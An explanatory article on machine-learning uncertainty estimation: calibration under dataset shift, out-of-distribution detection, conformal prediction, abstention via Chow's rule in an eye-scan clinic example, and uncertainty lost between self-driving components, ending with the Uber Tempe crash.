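Defenders of the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty argue that developers can separate the two by design. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) estimates epistemic uncertainty with one part of a network, which learns to predict the model's reducible errors, and aleatoric uncertainty with another, which learns to predict ambiguity, for example from disagreement between the people who labelled the data. On five benchmarks, this made the estimates much less correlated without reducing accuracy. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) tests a related model that first predicts concepts and then uses them to reach an answer. Correcting the concepts with the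 highest epistemic uncertainty had a different effect from correcting those with the highest aleatoric uncertainty.

These results show that a model can produce two different and useful signals, but they are weaker evidence that the signals measure aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in general. A network trained to predict disagreement between labellers should track it, and many datasets have only one label per example. Two flawed measures of the same thing could also behave differently. Wizgall and colleagues found that the methods with the least entangled estimates were not always the most accurate, so low correlation alone doesn't show that the signals measure the two kinds of uncertainty.

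The clinic needs only the total uncertainty if it sends every doubtful scan to a specialist. To choose between retaking a photograph and labelling scans from a new camera, it needs to know whether the uncertainty comes from the image or from a lack of training data. It could test whether the estimates separate the two by labelling a few hundred scans from the new camera, retraining the ensemble and checking whether disagreement among its members and errors both decrease on other scans from that camera.

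## Do uncertainty estimates hold up when conditions change?

Suppose a clinic has labelled several hundred scans from its new camera, retrained its ensemble on them, and found that the uncertainty estimates work. A year later, a software update changes how the camera processes its images. Doctors now need good estimates more than before, because the model may make more mistakes on the changed images. But the clinic can't check the estimates until it has labelled enough of these images, and by then patients will have depended on those estimates for weeks.

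*Trust-Aware Predictive Emissions Monitoring for Gas Turbine Fleets with Limited Labelled Data* (Potts, Hackney and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to predict nitrogen oxide emissions from each of 57 gas turbines when only one had measured emissions. The researchers trained an ensemble on that turbine and combined its uncertainty, a learned confidence score and the distance from the training data into a trust score from 0 to 100. Where they had measurements, more confident predictions were more accurate, with an average error of 0.070 over the most confident tenth and 0.202 over all predictions. On unfamiliar data, uncertainty rose and confidence fell, as they should. But without measurements from the other 56 turbines, nobody can tell whether a trust score of 80 means the same for them as for the first one.

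### Rudner and Toner's argument

Rudner and Toner think that this problem may never have a complete solution. Their argument has five steps:

1. Models in use meet conditions that their developers did not foresee.
2. Developers cannot collect test data for conditions they did not foresee.
3. An estimate that is well calibrated on the test data may be badly calibrated on data that differ from them in important ways.
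4. The methods with mathematical guarantees rely on unrealistic assumptions.
5. Nobody can therefore verify in advance that a model will report high uncertainty when it fails in new conditions.

They conclude that the best anyone can do is choose methods that perform well on carefully designed tests and build systems that account for the fact that a very confident model can still be wrong.

The first step holds better in some settings than in others. A car on public roads will eventually meet something nobody planned for, but a model that inspects one product under fixed lighting may not for years. Rudner and Toner accept that foreseen shifts are fairly easy to manage. Engineers who train a car in San Francisco and know it will also drive in Boston can collect data on snow. A narrow operational design domain therefore weakens the argument, as long as someone checks that the system stays inside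 it.

The second step is true almost by definition, though developers can simulate unforeseen conditions by keeping one kind of data out of training and testing on it. The third step establishes only that calibration may fail. Experiments are needed to find out how often and how badly it does.

Rudner and Toner give two examples of uncertainty estimation methods, Bayesian inference and conformal prediction. They consider exact Bayesian inference guaranteed to represent a model's uncertainty accurately, but impossible to compute in practice. This is too generous, because even exact inference is accurate only with the right prior and noise model. They are harsher on conformal prediction, claiming that its standard assumptions would be violated in all of their example problems where models tend to fail and better estimates are needed.

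A 90% coverage guarantee no longer applies to images from a new camera or a snowy road, because the new cases are not exchangeable with the calibration cases. But models can also fail when conditions have not changed, for example on blurred scans or patients with rare disorders that were part of the population all along. Exchangeability and 90% coverage still hold for that population as a whole, but coverage is an average and may be much lower for these patients.

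A small violation also has a limited effect on coverage. Suppose 5% of patients now have photographs from a new camera and the rest are as before. Even if the sets miss the true grade for all of those patients, overall coverage is at least 0.95 × 90% = 85.5%.

Rudner and Toner add that it is often impossible to detect when the assumption has failed. Whether a clinic can detect this depends on how quickly it learns the true grades. If specialists examine 100 recent patients and find that the sets missed the true grade for 25 of them, coverage is very unlikely to still be near 90%. A clinic that learns the true grade only after a year can't run this check in time.

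### What the 2019 benchmark found

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran the first large comparison of uncertainty estimation methods on test data that differ from the training data. They trained networks on handwritten digits, photographs (CIFAR-10, with ten classes, and ImageNet, with 1,000), newsgroup posts, 37 million records of online adverts, and bacterial DNA. They then gradually changed the test data. They rotated and moved the digits, replaced a growing share of the categories in the adverts with random ones, and distorted the photographs in 16 ways, such as blur and noise, at five strengths each.

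The table gives the calibration error (ECE) across the 80 distorted versions of each photograph collection. The upper quartile is the error that a quarter of the versions exceeded.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
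| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Deep ensemble (10 networks) | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Every method got worse as the distortion grew. Temperature scaling did well under mild distortion but lost much of its advantage under stronger distortion, as one would expect of a correction fitted to familiar data. In the earlier example, a scan with logits of 4 and 0 had a confidence of 88.1% at T = 2. If the model is right about only 70% of such scans after a software update, the correct temperature is about 4.7, which could not be worked out from the old data. On the adverts, temperature scaling was slightly worse than no correction, with a median error of 0.113 compared with 0.097.

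Ensembles did best on most measures, and five networks gave most of the benefit of ten. To check whether ensembles did better simply because they were larger, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in a single network, which did not help. But even the ensembles had serious failures. In the DNA test, the networks learned ten classes of bacteria and were then tested on sequences from those ten and 60 others. Of the answers the best method gave with at least 90% confidence, fewer than 65% were correct.

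Ovadia and colleagues also found that models with good calibration on ordinary test data did not usually stay well calibrated on shifted data. A developer who picks the best-calibrated model on familiar scans may therefore pick the wrong one for scans from a new camera.

### Have large pretrained models changed the result?

The networks in the 2019 benchmark learned each task from scratch. Most developers now start from a network that has already learned from millions of images. This has improved calibration, but the improvement depends heavily on the kind of image.

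*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) provides the most favourable evidence. It compared three newer networks with three older ones on ImageNet and 97 shifted versions of it. The newer networks were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094. On a new set of photographs, collected in the same way some years later, the newer networks' ECE fell by between 0.022 and 0.037, while the older networks' rose by between 0.016 and 0.051.

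ECE can improve under shift when a network starts out underconfident and its confidence then falls by less than its accuracy, because the two errors partly cancel. Suppose a network is right 86% of the time with an average confidence of 77%, a gap of 9 points. On harder images its accuracy drops by 10 points to 76%, but its confidence drops by only 4 points to 73%, so the gap shrinks to 3 points. If a developer had first used temperature scaling to raise the confidence to 86%, the same 4-point drop would leave it at 82%, which is 6 points above the accuracy.

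Hekler and colleagues found that, under the two strongest levels of distortion, temperature scaling raised the ECE of another new network, EVA, by 0.018 and 0.034 compared with no correction. The standard correction for familiar data can therefore make calibration worse on unfamiliar data.

Hekler and colleagues then repeated the test on medical images. They fine-tuned several networks on 10,015 photographs of skin lesions, in seven categories, and applied 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths. Some imitated problems in clinics, such as black corners or printed characters on the image. The old pattern returned, with calibration getting worse as accuracy fell for every network, old or new. ConvNeXt was still the most accurate and best calibrated. They conclude that the robustness on ImageNet came from pretraining on huge numbers of similar images, not from the design of the networks.

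Artificial distortions may be a poor guide to real changes, such as a new hospital. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, therefore studied only real changes. They trained 420 models on eight tasks, including mammograms from different scanners and tissue slides stained differently at different hospitals. For diabetic eye disease, they trained on 35,126 photographs from the US and tested on the French and Indian photographs that Poyrazer and colleagues also used. Models that started from a large pretrained network were better calibrated under shift than models trained from scratch, whichever correction the researchers applied. A larger network without pretraining did not give the same benefit. Averaging three models into an ensemble improved calibration further, and ensembles of pretrained models did best overall.

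The least favourable evidence comes from satellite images. In *Beyond Accuracy: Assessing Calibration of Geospatial Foundation Models*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested eight networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images, seven pretrained on ordinary photographs, and one with random features as a baseline. They kept each network fixed, trained a small final layer for each of four classification tasks, and then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images.

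On clear images, the average accuracy was 84% and both groups of pretrained networks had an ECE below 0.04. At the middle strength of cloud, accuracy fell to 34%, and all but one network had an ECE above 0.2. At the greatest strength, with cloud over the whole image, accuracy was 15% and the ECE ranged from 0.32 to 0.82. The models could not be expected to recognise land hidden by cloud, but their confidence should have collapsed. It stayed high, so having them abstain on their least confident answers could not remove the errors.

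Calibration on clear images also gave almost no information about calibration under cloud. When Lehmann and colleagues ranked the 16 networks both ways, the rank correlation was 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Temperature scaling and ensembles could not counteract the decline. Replacing the final layer with a Gaussian process roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images. The ensemble result is limited evidence against ensembles, because the five members shared one fixed network and differed only in the final layer, so all five lose any evidence of cloud that the network discards.

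Hekler and colleagues' explanation, that pretraining on similar images makes calibration robust, does not fit these results well. On two of the tasks, where all the networks received the same colour images, those pretrained on satellite images had an average ECE of 0.44 at the middle strength of cloud, compared with 0.25 for those pretrained on ordinary photographs. The satellite-pretrained networks' internal features changed less when cloud appeared, and their confidence hardly changed. Lehmann and colleagues suspect that the pretraining made these networks insensitive to disturbances, which keeps their confidence steady even when the disturbance hides the answer. They call this a hypothesis because their evidence is only correlational.

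Results for language models are similarly mixed. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a way to calibrate language models without labelled answers. After calibration on maths questions in some languages, its ECE on other languages was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the probabilities that the models gave to their own words. But one version that was very well calibrated on familiar questions did worse than those raw probabilities on a different set of maths problems. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) reports a training method with a lower ECE than most rivals at every strength of image distortion, though its own error could still grow as the distortion gets stronger.

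Pretraining has therefore reduced calibration error without removing the effect that Ovadia and colleagues found. A developer of an eye-scan model should probably start from a pretrained network and use an ensemble, but can't assume that either will keep the estimates reliable after the camera changes.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Developers can use out-of-distribution (OOD) detection to try to catch unfamiliar inputs and withhold the model's answers to them, instead of requiring correct confidence on every input. A detector scores each input, for example by its distance from the training examples in feature space or by 1 minus the highest softmax probability, and flags the input if the score is above a threshold.

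The choice of threshold is a trade-off between missed cases and false alarms. Suppose a clinic reads 10,000 scans a year, of which 100 are unlike anything in the training data. It sets the threshold so that 5% of ordinary scans trigger an alarm, and the detector catches 80% of the unfamiliar ones:

- 80 unfamiliar scans trigger an alarm, and 20 do not.
- 5% of the 9,900 ordinary scans, or 495, also trigger an alarm.
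- 495 of the 575 alarms, or 86%, are false.

A higher threshold might cut false alarms to 99, or 1% of ordinary scans, but catch only 50 of the unfamiliar scans. Researchers usually report AUROC, the chance that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one. AUROC summarises all thresholds, so it doesn't show how many false alarms the clinic would get at the threshold it uses. It also doesn't account for how rare unfamiliar scans are.

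A developer can set the detector's false-alarm rate using only ordinary scans, but measuring how many unfamiliar scans it catches requires examples of them. The available examples include only the kinds that someone anticipated and collected.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), including Rudner, tested what happens when developers tune a detector on such examples. They used networks trained on ImageNet and measured distance in feature space. When they kept only the directions that best separated familiar images from one known set of unfamiliar ones, the AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. But for one network, the 32 directions that worked best for one unfamiliar set made the detector worse on two others, one of texture close-ups and one of wildlife photographs. Similarly, a clinic that tunes its detector on photographs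 of hands may make it worse at detecting images from a new camera.

### Do detectors measure the wrong thing?

Li and colleagues think tuning alone won't solve the problem, because detectors don't measure what they should, which is whether an input comes from a different source than the training data. Feature-based detectors measure whether the network's internal representation of the input is unusual, and score-based detectors measure how uncertain the network is among the classes it was trained on. An input can come from a new source and still have an ordinary representation and a confident classification.

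In one experiment, a network trained on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks was tested on photographs of dogs. Its training had not required it to distinguish dogs from cats, so it gave them very similar features. A distance-based detector reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. A score-based detector can flag a blurred scan from the usual camera but miss a photograph of a hand that the model classifies as healthy with high confidence.

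To find out how much of this any detector could fix, Li and colleagues trained a classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which no developer could do in practice. On difficult sets, even this classifier could not fully separate the two. They call the remaining error irreducible for feature-based detectors. That is slightly too strong, because their classifier was linear and a more flexible one might separate the images better, although it would also need unfamiliar images for training.

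Some researchers argue that the usual improvements, including ensembles, larger models, and training with an extra "unseen" class, do not solve the problem. Another approach is to model the distribution of the training images directly and flag images with a low probability, but several research groups have found that such models can give unfamiliar images a higher probability than familiar ones. A likely reason is that plain, smooth images are easy to predict pixel by pixel, whatever they show.

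One can defend these detectors on the grounds that a clinic needs to know whether the model is likely to be wrong, not where a scan came from. By that standard, an alarm for a blurred scan from the usual camera is useful to the doctor, even though Li and colleagues' tests count it as a mistake, and a scan from a new camera needs no alarm if the model's output is correct. This defence answers only half of the criticism, because the confident answer about the hand is a failure by either standard.

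Corbière (2022), in *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving*, worked on detecting both errors on familiar inputs and inputs that are unfamiliar. One motivating case was a fatal 2016 crash involving a Tesla and a white truck. Corbière trained a second network to predict the score that the first one gives to the correct answer. If a driving model gives 80% to "sky" and 20% to "truck" for part of an image that shows a truck, its highest score is 80%, but the second network should output 20%. The second network's predictions ranked errors on familiar images better than the highest score did. The method has the same limit as a tuned detector, because the second network learns from mistakes in the data it has, and a new kind of vehicle may cause mistakes unlike any of them.

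### When detection can be learned

Theorists have asked whether a detector could learn to spot unfamiliar inputs from familiar data alone, if it had enough. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) extend results that Fang and colleagues published in 2022. They call detection "learnable" if, as training examples increase, the detector's error approaches the lowest that any detector of the same type could reach, whatever the unfamiliar inputs turn out to be. They found a condition that every learnable case must meet, and used it to prove that detection is not learnable in several settings, including the most general one, which allows any distribution of familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

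For example, suppose 10% of ordinary scans are dark, and half of the 1,000 inputs a clinic receives are unfamiliar. The unfamiliar inputs might all be dark too, or they might all be brightly coloured holiday photographs. The detector flags every holiday photograph, and the developer must decide whether it should also flag dark images.

| | Errors if it flags dark images | Errors if it does not | Fewest possible |
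|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar inputs are dark | 50 false alarms | 500 missed | 50 |
| Unfamiliar inputs are holiday photographs | 50 false alarms | 0 | 0 |

The right choice differs between the two worlds, but the training data are the same in both because they contain only ordinary scans. The developer therefore cannot tell from the data which choice is right, even with a million more ordinary scans. Either choice causes at least 50 avoidable errors in one of the worlds.

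The example depends on familiar and unfamiliar inputs looking alike, so the problem disappears if all unfamiliar inputs are easy to tell from scans. Fang and colleagues point out that some conditions of their impossibility theorems may not hold in practice, and they prove positive results for more restricted settings.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, find earlier theory too pessimistic, given that detectors work reasonably well in practice. Uniform learnability requires the same number of training examples to be enough for every problem in a class, while non-uniform learnability lets that number vary by problem. They show that several negative results become positive under the weaker, non-uniform definition, and they give algorithms for the learnable cases. For the clinic, this means that some number of scans would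 be enough, but it may have no way of knowing whether it has reached that number.

### Weighting the calibration cases

If developers know how conditions have changed, they can adjust conformal prediction with the same kind of weights that correct for shift in training. Let p_old(x) be how common scans like x are in the calibration data, and p_new(x) how common they are now. Each calibration patient gets the weight

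w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

The ordinary method counts all calibration patients equally and sets the cut-off so that 90% of their values fall below it. The weighted method sets the cut-off so that the patients below it hold 90% of the total weight, which includes the new patient's own weight. Tibshirani and colleagues proved in 2019 that this restores coverage of at least 90%, provided the weights are correct.

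The price is that the calibration data stretch less far. In the earlier example, where the share of patients over 70 rises from 10% to 30%, they get a weight of 3 and the others get 0.70/0.90 = 0.78. For 1,000 calibration patients, a standard formula estimates how many equally weighted patients would be as informative:

effective number = (Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / 1,444 ≈ 692

That is still plenty. But if patients over 70 were 1% of the calibration data and are now 50% of patients, each of them gets a weight of 50, and the effective sample size falls to about 40.

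The method also requires weights, which developers can estimate without new labels by training a classifier to tell old scans from new ones and converting its scores into ratios. This is easy for patients' ages, but Liu and colleagues note that exact distributions are often intractable for complex data, which include images. If a camera never appeared in the calibration data, p_old is zero for its scans and no weight can make up for the missing examples. As in training, even perfect weights cannot correct for a change in how clinics grade the disease.

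### Adjusting as the answers arrive

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, needs no knowledge of the shift. It makes the sets larger after each miss and slightly smaller after each success. Let α be the error rate the clinic wants, and αₜ the rate the method aims for with patient t. Once the true grade is known, errₜ is 1 if the set missed it and 0 if not, and the next aim is

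αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

where γ sets the size of the steps. Suppose α is 0.10, γ is 0.02, and the method starts at α₁ = 0.10. If the first set misses the true grade, then

α₂ = 0.10 + 0.02 × (0.10 − 1) = 0.082

The next set therefore has a coverage target of 91.8%. With 99 calibration patients, the cut-off moves from the 90th smallest value to the 92nd, because 100 × 0.918 = 91.8, which rounds up to 92. If this raises the cut-off from 0.85 to 0.88, the set includes every grade with a score of at least 12%, instead of 15%. If this set contains the true grade, the target error rate rises from 0.082 to 0.082 + 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.084, which lowers the coverage target to 91.6%. Nine successes cancel one miss, which matches the target of one error in ten.

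The long-run guarantee requires no assumption about the patients. Adding up the updates for T patients and rearranging gives

average error − α = (α₁ − αₜ₊₁ at the end) / (γT)

The final aim cannot be lower than about −0.02. A single miss can take the aim that far below zero, but once it is at zero or below, the method includes all five grades in every set, so there are no misses and the aim rises again. The error rate over the first T patients therefore exceeds the target by at most (0.10 + 0.02)/(0.02 × T). That is 6 percentage points after 100 patients and 0.6 points after 1,000, even if the camera changes every week.

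Like ordinary conformal coverage, this guarantee holds on average, not for each patient. The method adjusts only after its sets miss the correct answer, so misses are more likely for the first patients after a sudden change. Larger adjustment steps make it react faster but also make the set sizes vary more.

Most of all, the method needs the true outcomes quickly. A car's prediction of where a pedestrian will be in two seconds can be checked two seconds later, so the method can update almost continuously. An eye clinic may wait weeks for a specialist's examination, and if it examines only the patients the model refers, it never learns which patients the model missed.

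### Preparing for variety

The remaining option is to train the model on more varied data, by adding blur, noise and colour changes to the training images or by collecting images from many hospitals. But Rudner and Toner point out that a model trained to be uncertain about common kinds of image corruption may still fail on images from another hospital's equipment.

Roschewitz and colleagues found that adding unrelated images at the calibration stage can help. They added photographs of textures, such as fabric and bark, to the scans used for temperature scaling, about one for every ten scans. They set the correct output for these photographs to an equal score for every answer, such as 20% for each of five disease grades. This improved calibration under shift on all eight tasks for single models.

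Adding the extra images often made calibration worse on familiar data, including in the test on eye disease. This is probably because temperature scaling adjusts only one number, so it can lower the model's confidence about bark only by lowering its confidence about everything. The lower confidence helps if the model later receives harder images, but makes it underconfident if conditions stay the same. For ensembles, the extra images often made calibration worse under shift as well, perhaps because averaging several models already lowers their confidence. Roschewitz and colleagues recommend calibrating each member on ordinary data before averaging.

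Varied data also allow a more realistic test of calibration. A developer with labelled scans from six types of camera can train and calibrate on five, measure the ECE on the sixth, and repeat this until each type has been left out once. If the ECE is below 0.05 for five types and 0.20 for the other, the average of about 0.07 would look acceptable, but the developer would know that calibration on a new type of camera could be as bad as the worst result, or worse.

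## How does an uncertainty estimate lead to a safe action?

Once a clinic has a decent estimate of how likely the model is to be wrong about a scan, it can accept the model's answer or pay a specialist to look at the scan. The better choice depends on both how likely a mistake is and how serious it would be.

### Chow's rule

The standard way to choose is named after C. K. Chow, an engineer who worked on machines that read printed characters. Let p be the probability that the model's answer is wrong, C the cost of a wrong answer and R the cost of a review. If the clinic accepts the answer, it pays C with probability p and nothing otherwise, so its expected cost is p × C. If it asks for a review, it pays R whatever happens, assuming that the reviewer is always right. The clinic should therefore ask for a review when

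p × C > R, which means p > R/C

If we assign a loss of 500 to a missed disease and a loss of 5 to a review, the threshold for review is a 5/500, or 1%, chance of disease. A specialist should review every scan that the model calls "healthy" with less than 99% confidence.

The threshold is different for a "diseased" answer. If a needless referral costs 20, a review is worthwhile only when the chance of error is above 5/20, or 25%. So the clinic should review the scans whose probability of disease is between 1% and 75%. A single confidence threshold for both answers can't select this range. With a threshold of 99%, specialists would re-read many obvious cases of disease, and with a threshold of 75%, the clinic would send home patients with a one in five chance of being ill.

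Chow's rule needs the true error probability p, and an overconfident model understates it. If the model gives a group of "healthy" answers an error probability of 0.5%, the clinic expects each to cost 0.005 × 500 = 2.5, less than the 5 for a review, and accepts them all. If the true probability is 3%, each answer has an expected cost of 15. Over 1,000 such scans, the clinic misses 30 cases of disease, at a total cost of 15,000 instead of the 5,000 for reviewing every scan.

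Underconfidence does much less damage here, wasting at most 5 per scan compared with up to 495 for overconfidence. If the model's estimate is 3% and the true probability is 0.5%, the clinic pays 5 for a review when accepting the answer would have cost 2.5 on average. A clinic that doubts its model's calibration therefore has good reason to send more scans to review than the rule requires.

### How much should the model answer?

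Developers can also set the threshold from measured errors, without assuming that the model's probabilities are accurate. They sort labelled test cases by confidence, accept the most confident answers first, and plot the error rate among accepted answers against the share of cases accepted. The table applies this method to 10,000 invented scans that a model labels "healthy", using the same costs and assuming that the reviewer makes no mistakes.

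| Answered share | Missed diseases | Error rate among all accepted answers | Error rate in the last fifth added | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 0.10% | 0.1% | 41,000 |
| 40% | 8 | 0.20% | 0.3% | 34,000 |
| 60% | 24 | 0.40% | 0.8% | 32,000 |
| 80% | 64 | 0.80% | 2.0% | 42,000 |
| 100% | 264 | 2.64% | 10.0% | 132,000 |

Answering 60% of the scans has the lowest cost in the table. Chow's rule applies the 1% threshold to each scan, not to the average over accepted scans. Answering 80% therefore costs more, even though the error rate among accepted answers is only 0.80%. The last 2,000 scans accepted at 80% have an error rate of 2%, so accepting each one costs 10 on average, while reviewing it costs 5.

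If confidence were unrelated to errors, the curve would be flat at 2.64% and the clinic would gain nothing by choosing which scans to review. The steeper the curve, the more errors a given number of reviews prevents. Like AUROC, the curve depends only on the order of the cases, not on calibration. Abstention can also make accuracy worse for some groups of patients even when average accuracy improves.

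Measuring the curve near the threshold takes a lot of data. The third fifth of the scans contains 16 errors in 2,000, and the 95% confidence interval for its error rate runs from about 0.5% to 1.3%. Even with 10,000 labelled scans, the clinic can't be sure that it should accept these answers.

Neither Chow's rule nor the curve helps with a patient unlike any in the test data. Take a simple model that diagnoses swelling from the thickness of the retina. All its training scans measured between 200 and 400 micrometres, and it learned the formula

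log(p_disease / p_healthy) = (thickness − 300) / 20

At 300 micrometres, the decision boundary, both answers score 50%. At 400, "diseased" scores 99.3%. If a faulty scanner reports 600, the score is 99.99997%, higher than for any patient in the training data, even though the measurement is impossible. This happens because the formula continues a straight line into a region with no data. Distance from the boundary means little there, as *On the Safety of Machine Learning* warned, so the clinic has to check whether a scan is familiar before it applies Chow's rule to the score.

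### A wrapper for cancer slides

TRUECAM, a system for pathology, checks for both unfamiliar and doubtful cases. Pathologists diagnose many cancers by examining thin slices of tissue on glass slides, which hospitals now often scan into very large digital images. PolyU (2026), the Hong Kong university whose researchers led the work, describes TRUECAM as a framework that developers can put around an existing model, whatever its size or design. It has three functions:

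- It detects slides outside the model's scope and prompts a pathologist to review them.
- It removes regions of the image that are too ambiguous to judge.
- It applies conformal prediction to the result, to keep the error rate within a chosen limit.

The researchers tested TRUECAM mainly on telling apart subtypes of non-small cell lung cancer. They also tested it on subtypes of breast, brain and kidney cancer and on a task with 46 classes of cancer. They applied it to both specialised models and large general-purpose ones. According to PolyU, models with the wrapper were consistently more accurate, robust, interpretable and fair than the same models without it, and needed less data. The results appeared in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*.

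The order of the functions makes sense because a filter for unfamiliar slides removes some of those that would violate conformal prediction's assumption of exchangeability. Developers have to apply the same filter to the calibration slides, or the filter itself will make the calibration slides differ from the new ones. Slides from an unfamiliar hospital that pass the filter can still invalidate the guarantee.

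The guaranteed error rate is an average over all slides, so the rate can be higher among slides that get a single answer. With two subtypes, a conformal set that contains both can't be wrong, but it leaves the diagnosis to the pathologist. If the target is 5% and a fifth of slides get both subtypes, all the errors fall among the other four fifths, where the error rate can reach 5/0.8, or 6.25%. Similarly, a wrapped model can look more accurate partly because the wrapper has passed the hardest slides to a person, so a fair comparison has to report how many slides were passed on.

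These computational experiments tested which slides the software would flag. A hospital would still have to find out whether the flags improve pathologists' diagnoses.

### What people do with a warning

There is little clinical experience to draw on. In their review of recent research, *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Lechuga López, Elsharief and colleagues (2025) reported that uncertainty estimation is still not common in clinical applications.

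A trial of another kind of flag gives some reason for caution. In the randomised LungIMPACT trial, which ran across five groups of hospitals in England, software flagged abnormal chest X-rays so that radiologists could read them first. UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the trial, calls it the largest of its kind. Radiologists reported sooner, but the time from X-ray to cancer diagnosis did not fall significantly.

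The flags in LungIMPACT marked likely disease, not uncertainty, so the trial doesn't show how doctors respond to a warning that the model may be wrong. It does show that a flag can work as intended and still not help patients. The researchers changed only the order in which X-rays were read, so patients whose X-rays were read first presumably still had to wait for the later steps in the usual care pathway. An uncertainty flag could fail in the same way if it sends scans to a specialist who has no time to read them.

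Too many warnings can also make each one less effective, which hospital staff call alarm fatigue. Chow's rule makes this hard to avoid when mistakes are serious. At a threshold of 1%, the model's answers for the least doubtful scans sent to review have a 99% chance of being correct. In the earlier table, a clinic that accepts 60% of answers sends 4,000 scans to specialists, who find a missed disease in 240. The other 94% of reviews confirm the model's answer, and specialists who see that all day may start to look less carefully.

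The rule can take this into account. If reviewers catch a fraction r of the model's mistakes, a review prevents an expected cost of r × p × C, so it is worth paying for only when

p > R/(r × C)

With reviewers who catch half the mistakes, the threshold doubles from 1% to 2%. But r itself may depend on the workload. Say that specialists catch 90% of mistakes when they review 2,000 scans and 70% when they review 4,000:

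| Scans reviewed | Missed among accepted answers | Missed by reviewers | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 64 | 20 of 200 | 84 |
| 4,000 | 24 | 72 of 240 | 96 |

With these invented figures, doubling the reviews causes more missed diseases. A clinic can measure its own r by mixing in scans with known mistakes and counting how many the specialists catch.

Sargeant and colleagues cite studies in which uncertainty information sometimes made decisions worse, so developers who add a confidence display should test the doctor and the model together.

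### How uncertainty gets lost between components

In a clinic, a doctor usually sees the model's output directly, but in a self-driving car the output passes through several more programs before the car acts. A detector finds objects in each camera image or laser scan, a tracker links the detections over time and estimates how each object is moving, and a planner chooses the car's path. The tracker and the planner can each discard the uncertainty estimates they receive.

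The simplest way to lose information is to pass on only the most likely answer. Imagine that a detector gives an object 45% for bicycle, 35% for vehicle and 20% for pedestrian, and that the chances of each crossing the car's path are 5%, 1% and 80%. The overall chance of a crossing is

0.45 × 5% + 0.35 × 1% + 0.20 × 80% = 18.6%

A planner that receives only the word "bicycle" uses a chance of 5%. If its rule is to slow down whenever the chance is above 10%, it won't slow down here, although it should.

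Trackers lose information in a less obvious way. They combine many measurements to estimate a position more precisely, which requires assumptions about the measurement errors. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) examines these assumptions for a camera system that detects other aircraft. Its authors come from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops learned software for aircraft. Standard tracking methods assume that the errors average zero, have a known spread and are uncorrelated from one image to the next.

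A brief glitch fits the last assumption fairly well, because the error may vanish when a few pixels change. But if the network had too little training data for, say, aircraft against snow, it will probably make similar errors in image after image. For n measurements, each with a standard deviation of σ and a correlation of ρ with each of the others, the variance of their average is

(σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

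If ten measurements each have a σ of 1 metre and their errors are uncorrelated, their average has a standard deviation of 0.32 metres. If ρ is 0.8, it is 0.91 metres. A tracker that assumes no correlation would therefore understate the standard deviation by a factor of almost three, even if the detector's uncertainty estimate for every image was right. Cima and colleagues advise developers to look for operating conditions where errors are systematically higher, since a good overall average can hide them.

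### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed how the car's software had classified her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
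| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. That alone need not have been fatal, because her successive positions showed that she was moving across the road. But each time the classification changed, the software ignored her earlier positions and predicted her path from what objects of the new type usually do. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would travel along their lane, and it treated unknown objects as stationary.

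The NTSB does not discuss whether the classifier's scores were calibrated, and better calibration might have made no difference. The repeated switching between labels already showed that the classification was uncertain. The sensors had measured the pedestrian's movement well enough, but the software discarded her earlier positions whenever the label changed. A tracker that had kept those positions could have predicted that she would cross under any of the three labels.

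The car had time to act on such a prediction. At 2.5 seconds before impact, it was nearly 50 metres away. If it had started braking then and increased the force as quickly as Uber's limits allowed, it would have needed about 42 metres to stop.

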